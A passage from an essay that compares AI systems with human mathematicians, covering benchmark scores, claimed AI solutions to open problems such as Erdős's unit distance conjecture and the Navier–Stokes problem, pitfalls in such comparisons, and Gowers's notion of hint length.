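The paper argues from history and does not test the theory. Aenugu chose eight innovations that fit the pattern, without counting bottlenecks that produced nothing or good concepts that appeared without a bottleneck. She acknowledges that nobody has shown that boredom causes people to restructure a problem, and she leaves open how they come up with new concepts. Her suggestion that machines would invent better abstractions if they had something like boredom is also untested. She cites a test in which GPT-2 learned the idea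 of zero from a few examples but couldn't invent it, though GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019.

Jeffrey Elman tested a related claim about memory limits on a much smaller network, and reported in 1993 that it learned an artificial grammar only if its memory started small and grew. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found no benefit from starting small, and their networks often did better with the full language from the beginning. This doesn't refute Aenugu, since learning a grammar is different from inventing group theory, but it shows that a plausible argument that limits help can be wrong.

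Current AI gives her argument some support. According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, AI systems have larger working memories and work faster than people, but are still weak at building new theories. That might be because they lack our limits, or because their training rewards answers but seldom concepts.

An abstraction that saves most mathematicians time can also cause them all to miss the same solution. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had posed in 1966. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, mathematicians had translated such problems into the language of probability, which felt natural. The model's proof used less intuitive methods throughout, and the habit of translating into probability had made that approach hard to see.

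### What notation, writing and colleagues change

Most mathematicians use aids such as good notation, which fits more into each slot of working memory. A system of 50 equations in 50 unknowns has 2,500 coefficients, but matrix notation writes it as $A\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}$, with three letters that are easy to hold in mind. Descartes wanted the shortest possible symbols so that he could remember many relations at once.

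Writing removes much of the burden on memory, so ten-digit multiplication is routine with a pencil. For problems like the cake graphs, paper helps most when combined with a concept that splits the problem.

Collaboration lets mathematicians complete work that no one person could. In 2009 Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help prove a theorem. According to Michael Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery*, 27 people wrote about 800 comments in 37 days, by which time Gowers thought they had probably succeeded. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, took about a hundred mathematicians several decades and more than 10,000 pages.

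A proof that size may remain after everyone who understands it has died. A contributor to the blog discussion *Last Person Standing* (2009) suggested that a complete formal proof could let mathematicians keep using the result with confidence even then. In 2012, after six years of work, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of one important part, a theorem whose original proof filled 255 pages. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but anyone who wants to adapt the argument still has to understand it.

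AI now also does some of the search, which leaves understanding as a larger share of the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) writes that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that it raises mathematical productivity by only about 50 per cent. If the parts that AI handles now took no time at all, that gain would mean they had been only a third of the job.

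## Comparing machines and mathematicians on the same problems

Comparing what machines and mathematicians achieve on the same problems helps show how much mathematics people leave undone, which facts about neurons and working memory can't do. How much it shows depends on where the problems come from. If people set a problem and already know the answer, a machine can at best match them. A problem that people have tried hard and failed to solve is more revealing, because a machine that solves it proves there was room to improve on what people had done.

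### School competitions

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth a total of 42 points. Skuse reports in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the six problems in 2024. That would have earned a silver medal, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one of the programs needed three days to solve three of them.

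In 2025, experimental systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the students' time limit, working from the problems' ordinary wording. Each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its answers and announced the score itself, but it published the solutions for anyone to check. Five students solved all six problems that year, outscoring both systems.

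The contest can show that a machine has caught up with the best students, but even a perfect score would be little evidence of how far beyond them it could go. The organisers choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve in about an hour and a half each. Someone who only just solves all six gets the same 42 points as someone who could have solved sixty.

Models have also come close to the maximum score on older tests. MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, came out in 2021, when the best models scored about 5 per cent and an average computer science PhD student scored about 40. By 2024 OpenAI's model o1 scored 94.8 per cent. That was well above the PhD student's score, but no model could outscore the people who wrote the problems, because they knew all the answers.

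### Research problems with known answers

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built a harder test called FrontierMath. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5 per cent to almost 100 in fourteen months. The first and last figures below come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

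| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test exhausted.

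The test changed halfway through because many of its problems contained errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and dropped seven. In the easier tiers it corrected 123 and dropped five. In total, it corrected or dropped 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent.

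The corrections make part of the rise look larger than it was. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 per cent by solving 18 of the 48 problems then used for scoring. If nobody could have scored on the 19 faulty problems, it solved about 60 per cent of the sound ones, so the improvement from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 was much smaller than the difference in their scores. The same adjustment raises the July 2025 score only to about 8 per cent, so most of the rise was real.

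OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of those 48, but there is no sign that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 it couldn't.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, so the errors are also evidence about human reliability. Writing a question with a single checkable answer isn't most mathematicians' daily work, but a 42 per cent error rate is a reminder that many mistakes in human mathematics go unnoticed until somebody has a reason to look for them.

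FrontierMath has no comparable human score. Its problems come from so many branches of mathematics that probably no one person could solve most of them, and Astra very likely knows more mathematics than any individual. But someone already knew the answer to each problem, so a near-perfect score puts the machine level with a large committee of specialists. A better mathematician than the whole committee would get much the same score.

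A right answer can also come from bad reasoning, so First Proof, a test that a group of 11 mathematicians set up in 2026, requires proofs. Its ten problems came from the group's own research, and each had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. In the first round, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind solved about half. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees judged 39 proofs without knowing who or what had written them. At least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. Mathematicians had solved all ten, but only because the organisers had chosen problems they could already prove.

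### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch also made a test entirely out of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were open in August 2026. For the test, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he thought were especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

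In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a model gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 on computing or working for 72 hours, whichever comes first. It works without human help or the internet, but it can run programs and search a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With so few conjectures, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 10 per cent.

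Astra solved a third conjecture in the same run, but the solution cost 405 dollars. Epoch had metered the spending at another model's prices, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score.

Epoch then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68. That took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

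| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose selections all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | Colours needed for networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | Branching patterns inside networks | Proof | 1 of 3 | 363 |
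| 571 | How many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | 617 |

Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63 conjectures, with two to five attempts on each, and every attempt failed. Astra may still be close to solving some of those conjectures. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, three attempts would all fail about 30 per cent of the time.

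Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The goal is to find a set of $n$ positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, with the largest number as small as possible. Doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number would always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. For large sets, the best previous construction had a largest number of about 0.22 of $2^n$. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

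This is direct evidence of room for improvement beyond human performance. People had known about the question for 95 years, and a machine answered it with $405 of computing in one of its successful attempts.

Erdős and two colleagues had also expected the opposite of what Astra proved in problem 74. A mathematician who believes a statement tends to spend longer trying to prove it than to refute it, whereas a machine can put equal effort into both. That may explain some of Astra's success. If so, people could close part of the gap by doubting their conjectures more, without becoming any better at proofs.

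The scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do, because the models also have to write everything in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to Erdős's unit distance problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the standard library lacked a deep theorem the proof used.

Astra's score of 3 per cent can't be fairly compared with a score of zero for people, because no mathematicians took the test under the same rules and Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. He left out the 565 problems on his website that were no longer open, most of which people had solved. A fair contest would use problems that neither side had seen and give both the same budget. At 50 dollars an hour, 300 dollars would pay a mathematician for six hours, and it would be surprising if anyone solved one of these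 problems in that time.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, a quarter of the list in about two months. Many of the solutions were in a single release from OpenAI, but the count includes solutions from anyone, regardless of cost.

### The Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's ten problems

The most famous results of 2026 came from the companies themselves, without a fixed budget or a published list of problems.

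The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. One such rule turns $(x, y)$ into $(x+y^2, y)$, and subtracting $y^2$ from the first number undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture is that if a rule's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original one.

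On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a three-variable counterexample to the conjecture. He said that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had found it. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-variable version.

Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample like this by calculating the determinant and confirming that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Readers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic about the mathematics. It is harder to check how much Alpöge steered the model.

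On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the company's claim that several were "of broad interest across mathematics as a whole." One result is that some groups are not *sofic*. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of it as closely as you like. Nobody had known whether every group was sofic.

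OpenAI supplied Lean proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, TheZvi thought the results looked good so far, but warned that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the announcement describes the result correctly. Lean checks that the steps prove the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

Two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, have since proved in ordinary chat sessions that non-sofic groups exist. Progress had been held back partly because nobody had given them the problem. But the people who did so already knew that a model could solve it, which is a valuable hint. Identifying one solvable problem among a thousand takes about ten bits of information.

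### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution.

The official Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under statements C and D, a flow can break down, and an outside force is allowed if it is smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to prove C and D. The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force and becomes a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without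 limit, although its energy stays finite.

About 10,000 *agents*, copies of an unreleased model that could run programs and send each other messages, worked on the problem at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Three million dollars would pay a mathematician 100,000 dollars a year for 30 years.

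By OpenAI's own account, its staff steered the agents a good deal, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls them autonomous. The staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used another AI system to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded.

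People had also done much of the mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to add up infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the total develops a singularity. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

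Credit is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI says it started its run after hearing a rumour, which turned out to be about the pair's work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI denies this, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the frictionless problem with an outside force.

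The Lean check makes an error in the September proof unlikely, but whether the proof counts as solving the Millennium problem is less settled. In late November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* treated the question as settled, while Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* counted only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, as solved before that month. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

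On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with the stronger claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. This is closer to what many people imagine the problem to be, because the infinite speed can't be attributed to a cleverly chosen force. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the Lean statement matched the real problem, and that the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

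### The 722 manuscripts and the weeks after

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

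The results in the release need to be judged separately. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* mentions claimed proofs of two cases of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that this result removes some technical difficulties from his work. But by late November nobody had verified it, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

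More results followed on 23 and 24 November. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Three programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but there is no record yet of a full review by human experts. OpenAI also claimed to have settled the *sunflower conjecture*, which is on Epoch's list of 68, but the claim came too late to be included in the count of 17.

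Multiplying two square tables of numbers with $n$ rows takes about $n^3$ steps by the school method. Mathematicians have gradually lowered the exponent since 1969, to about 2.371 by 2024. In one of its November papers, OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, and claims to have a method that achieves it and a proof that none can do better. If that is right, the best human method takes about five times as many steps as necessary for a table with a million rows, leaving aside constant factors. Those factors matter in practice, and mathematicians say the algorithms are too impractical to use today. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, nobody had fully verified the proof by 1 December.

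The main new claim at the start of December came from Anthropic, which said that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical weaknesses in *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Cryptography is the best source of problems that might be equally hard for everyone, so a confirmed weakness would matter for the whole debate. So far no AI system has publicly broken any widely used encryption.

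### How comparisons go wrong

Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that companies announce successes but not failures. OpenAI didn't say how many problems Astra had tried before it solved the ten in August. At the rate Astra managed in Epoch's official run, ten solutions would take about 340 attempts. An earlier AI system, whose developers reported every attempt, tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine.

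An attempt stopped early shouldn't count as a failure either. OpenAI's agents started on all the open Millennium problems in September, including P versus NP, but the company moved them to Navier–Stokes within days. Their lack of success on the others is so far very weak evidence that those problems are beyond the agents.

Mathematicians, like machines, look more successful than they are when their failures go unreported. A mathematician's list of publications doesn't include the problems she gave up on, and nobody knows the average mathematician's success rate on open problems.

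A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is hard or because nobody was interested. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that simple changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. Solving a problem like that doesn't show that AI can do something mathematicians couldn't have done. Bloom estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the calibre of those on Epoch's list.

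For some problems, there is good evidence that mathematicians tried hard to solve them. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Timothy Gowers spent considerable time on two problems that an OpenAI model then solved on its first attempt. Two problems are a small sample, but Gowers is one of the best mathematicians alive.

The answer may also be in the literature already. GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems in papers that Bloom didn't know about. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved ten open problems, and Bloom called the announcement a dramatic misrepresentation. Finding those papers was useful, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

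More often, the literature contains most of the answer. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but a machine that starts from a nearly complete answer is less far ahead of them. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had come close enough to solving Navier–Stokes that they or someone else might have finished within a few years. In that case the machine's advantage was mostly time. Problem 1 looks more like something mathematicians had missed, because the best lower bound for the largest number in the set still had the same form as the one Erdős and a colleague proved decades earlier.

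Human help is the hardest thing to measure, because a few words can save an enormous amount of searching. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) argues that the hardest part of research is knowing which problems current tools can solve and which approach to try. For Navier–Stokes, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied an approach, and a rumour suggested that the problem could now be solved. Epoch's test gave Astra neither kind of help, apart from what it could find in the stored papers. Astra's two solutions, which cost less than $300 each, are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do alone than the far more famous Navier–Stokes proof, which cost millions.

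## Separating better reasoning from more reasoning

Astra's two low-cost solutions show that a machine working alone can settle questions people had left open, but they don't show why it succeeded where people had not. It may have tried more ideas than a person has time for, used a theorem from a distant field, kept going after a person would have given up, or made better choices at each step.

If a mathematician had an identical twin who thought ten times faster, the twin would solve more problems, but that wouldn't show that the slower one reasons badly. The same is true of a twin who had read ten times as much or never got bored. Only better choices made with the same knowledge and number of attempts show directly that people reason below the optimum.

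### Testing each advantage separately

Speed is the easiest of a machine's advantages to control for. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes a model producing PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. To test whether such a model is only faster, an experimenter could limit it to the number of tokens a person could think in the time allowed. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, so someone who talked non-stop for a working year of 2,000 hours would produce about 24 million tokens. If a machine limited to that many tokens still solved more problems than mathematicians who had a year each, its advantage wouldn't come from doing more reasoning. The conversion is crude, since much mathematical thought isn't in words.

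Breadth of knowledge is much harder to remove. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have had only limited access to the mathematical literature. Otherwise an idea that looks original may come from a paper the experimenter hasn't read. The alternative is to give the people more breadth by assembling a team who together know all the relevant fields.

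An experimenter could test whether a machine's advantage over mathematicians comes from persistence by telling the mathematicians that a solution exists, or which side of a conjecture is true, and paying them to keep going. If they then solved as many problems as the machine, persistence would explain most of its advantage.

Judgement is the advantage that remains once the others are removed. An experimenter could also measure it directly by showing people and machines the same half-finished proof and asking which step to try next. In chess endings, the answers can be checked against a tablebase, a database of solved positions. Mathematics has no equivalent, so a grader may reject a step that seems to lead nowhere but is the start of a proof nobody has found.

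An easier method is to read the machine's reasoning. Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025), in *Beyond benchmark scores*, asked 14 mathematicians to examine 29 attempts at FrontierMath problems by OpenAI's o3-mini-high. On about two-thirds of the attempts, they gave the model at least three out of five for bringing in relevant results. But one complained that it made no real progress after trying a few favourite ideas. About three-quarters of the attempts contained invented or misremembered facts. So the model's breadth of knowledge was well ahead of its judgement. The model is long out of date, but mathematicians have since examined a far more successful piece of machine reasoning in the same way.

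### Erdős's question about unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$.

Shrinking the spacing of a 16 by 16 grid from 1 to 1/5 increases the number of pairs at unit distance from 480 to 976. Points five steps apart along a row or column are now one unit apart, and so are points separated by three steps along one axis and four along the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. A point far from the edges has 12 neighbours at unit distance instead of 4.

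Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* also works out a spacing of $1/\sqrt{65}$. Since 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, each point could have 16 neighbours, but the total falls to 912 because too many of them lie outside the grid. Larger grids can use larger numbers of this kind. Erdős showed that a well-chosen spacing gives at least

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a fixed positive number. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, every large enough set of points has fewer than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs. The best upper limit anyone has proved, from 1984, is much higher, at a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

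Mathematicians had not neglected this problem. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon writes that he believes everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős eventually offered 500 dollars for a proof or disproof.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. For some fixed $\delta > 0$, the proof gives arbitrarily large arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used another AI system to improve the exposition.

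### From the square grid to number fields

The new construction is easiest to follow if we write each point of the grid as a complex number. The point that is $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up becomes $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. When $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, $a+bi$ is a *Gaussian integer*.

Some ordinary primes split into smaller factors among the Gaussian integers. For example, $5=(2+i)(2-i)$ and $13=(3+2i)(3-2i)$. Taking one factor from each pair gives $4+7i$, $8-i$ and their mirror images, $4-7i$ and $8+i$. Rotating these four numbers by quarter turns gives all 16 neighbours for 65. Multiplying 65 by another prime that splits, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours again.

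But each doubling of the neighbours takes more points than the last. A larger number means a larger circle of neighbours, and the grid has to grow to contain it. Each new prime therefore multiplies the number of points needed by roughly its own size. The first doubling takes about 5 times as many points, the next 13 times, then 17 times, 29 times, and so on without end, so the advantage over an ordinary grid fades.

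The model's proof keeps what each doubling requires fixed. It replaces the Gaussian integers with the integers of a larger *number field*. A number field contains the rational numbers, some extra numbers such as $i$ and $\sqrt5$, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. Its *degree* is how many rational numbers it takes to specify one member. A number $a+bi$ needs two, and $a+bi+c\sqrt5+di\sqrt5$ needs four.

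Each number in the larger field has several versions, which we get by switching the signs of roots. For example, $1+\sqrt5$, about 3.24, has another version $1-\sqrt5$, about −1.24. Together, a number's versions give the coordinates of a point in a higher-dimensional space, where the field's integers form a regular grid. We keep only the grid points whose versions all lie within some fixed distance of zero, and then discard all but one version of each. This projects part of the grid onto a finite set of points in the plane.

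To get many unit distances, we need many numbers of size 1 that can be added to one point of the set to give another. Dividing $2+i$ by its mirror image, $2-i$, gives $(3+4i)/5$, which has size 1, and the same method works in larger fields. The proof uses fields in which any number of size 1 in one version has size 1 in every version. Adding such a number moves a point by one unit in every version, so the new point rarely lands far outside the set.

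A prime that splits completely in a field of degree $2f$ breaks into $f$ mirror-image pairs. Choosing one member of each pair gives $2^f$ combinations. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, but the proof groups the combinations into classes and shows that the largest class yields enough numbers.

The last step is to let the degree grow. Suppose each increase in $f$ multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the neighbours of each point by 2. After $f$ increases there are $n = 1000^f$ points, each with $2^f$ neighbours. Since 2 is about $1000^{0.1}$, each point has about $n^{0.1}$ neighbours, however large $n$ becomes.

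In most sequences of fields, the larger grid gets sparser as the degree grows, which cancels the gain. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences, called *class field towers*, in which the sparseness stays below a fixed limit. Algebraic number theorists knew these towers well, but hardly anyone had connected them with distances in the plane.

The number theorist Will Sawin has since shown that $\delta$ can be at least 0.014. Because $n$ has to grow by a factor of about $3\times10^{21}$ for $n^{0.014}$ to double, nobody could have noticed such an advantage by trying small cases. Understanding AI gives an arrangement of 1,345 points, built in a similar way, that has only 5,916 unit distances, compared with 7,632 for a square grid of 1,296 points.

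### What the experts simplified

Alon and colleagues give a proof that takes only a few pages if the reader knows some graduate-level number theory. OpenAI's model had used many primes, taking each factor once. It needed enough primes to outweigh the sparseness of the grid, but each one added a restriction on the tower, and too many restrictions could stop the tower from being infinite.

After reading the model's proof, Sawin saw that a single prime is enough. Taking a factor up to $k$ times gives $k+1$ choices instead of 2, so a large enough $k$ can outweigh any fixed amount of sparseness. Alon and colleagues use the prime 101 and a $k$ of nearly 10^18, which is why the exponent in their explicit version exceeds 1 by only about $6\times10^{-38}$. They also note that a stronger theorem about towers, already in the literature, would have made the model's balancing unnecessary.

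So the model's judgement was not optimal either. It took a harder route than it needed to and did not use a published theorem that would have helped. However, the experts had the finished proof, and tidying a proof is much easier than finding one.

### Why people missed it

Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find this construction:

1. Spend significant time on the unit distance problem.
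2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. Think it worthwhile to extend the original grid to other number fields, and spend a long time exploring them.
4. Know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems could supply the towers.

Bloom doesn't estimate how rare each condition is, but if each held independently for one mathematician in ten, all four would hold for one in 10,000. The conditions mostly concern what people worked on, believed and happened to know, and how long they persisted. None requires exceptional skill at any single step of a proof.

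Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, came fairly close. He briefly tried to build a counterexample from a changing family of number fields, but kept their degree bounded and made no progress. He thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea frightening because it involves so many choices, such as how large the primes should be, and often fails.

Sawin explains that the natural generalisation is to fix a larger field and take more and more of its integers. This gives exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help. The bound improves only if one fixes the size of the region and lets the degree grow. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* makes a similar point, that even the few people looking for a counterexample were unlikely to follow such a tedious path with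 no hint of success.

People may have been right to stop. A mathematician has only a few decades to work, so it is usually sensible to abandon an approach that shows no progress. There was also evidence for the conjecture, since Alon and two colleagues had proved that it holds for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane. A resource-rational mathematician could therefore have stopped too, and missed the proof.

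The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people could have found the counterexample. If someone had assembled experts like the paper's authors a month earlier and asked them for one, she believes they would have succeeded in about the time the authors actually spent on the model's solution. If she is right, people could already reason well enough to find it, but nobody had any particular reason to assemble a group to look. Nobody can now run that experiment with the same experts, and Tsimerman warns that a completed proof always looks more obvious than it was.

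The best evidence that the model also had good judgement comes from its reasoning. The number theorist Arul Shankar reports that it spent most of its effort trying to construct a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas, but once it reached the crucial one it worked out the proof quite methodically. Recognising the right idea among so many is a large part of what mathematicians mean by judgement. Shankar suggests that the model had some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions, but he doesn't claim to have isolated the model's judgement.

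### Hint length

Gowers, another coauthor of the paper, describes an informal measure of how hard a proof is to find. A proof's *hint length* is the number of bits in the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He imagines a book that translates strings of bits into hints, with the shortest strings for the most frequently useful hints. "Look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" might take one bit each.

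An expert can always do without a $k$-bit hint by trying every string of $k$ bits, and there are $2^k$ of them. Gowers therefore suggests measuring the cost of a proof as something like

$$2^k+t$$

where $t$ is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. Suppose it takes an hour to try each string, and an expert would need 5,000 hours with no hints, 600 with 8 bits and 20 with 12 bits. The costs are then about 5,000, 856 and 4,116 hours, so the cheapest plan is to search for 8 bits of hints and work out the rest.

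The formula assumes that wrong hints are quick to reject. If the expert had to follow each one for the full time $t$, the total time would be closer to $2^k\times t$. Gowers acknowledges that his version leaves out the time spent exploring possible hints, and thinks it could be adjusted.

Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so even much more computation allows only a few more bits, just as greater speed allows only a few more steps in a blind search.

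| Increase in the number of attempts | Extra bits of hint |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 million times | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 30 |

A thousandfold larger computing budget is worth about 10 bits, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. That is enough to replace one hint chosen from a thousand equally likely ones. A person can also supply such a hint. Anthropic (2026) reports that, for one of the First Proof problems, OpenAI prompted the model to try a "BSS barrier type argument", a specific technique for problems about networks. If the model would otherwise have had to choose blindly among a thousand techniques, that prompt helped as much as a thousand times the computing.

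### How long a hint the unit distance proof needed

Gowers suggests three hints for the unit distance problem. The first is to look for a counterexample, the second is to generalise the best known construction, and the third is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping to small primes. He got the third from Sawin, who thought it would help substantially but probably wouldn't reduce the rest to an exercise.

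Gowers thinks the hints are fairly short in total. The advice to generalise the best construction applies to a great many problems, so it would have a short code in the book. The hint about fields of increasing degree is more specific, but it can be shorter because number fields have already come up by then. Many of the other ideas were in the literature, so an expert would already know them or need only the hint "look it up".

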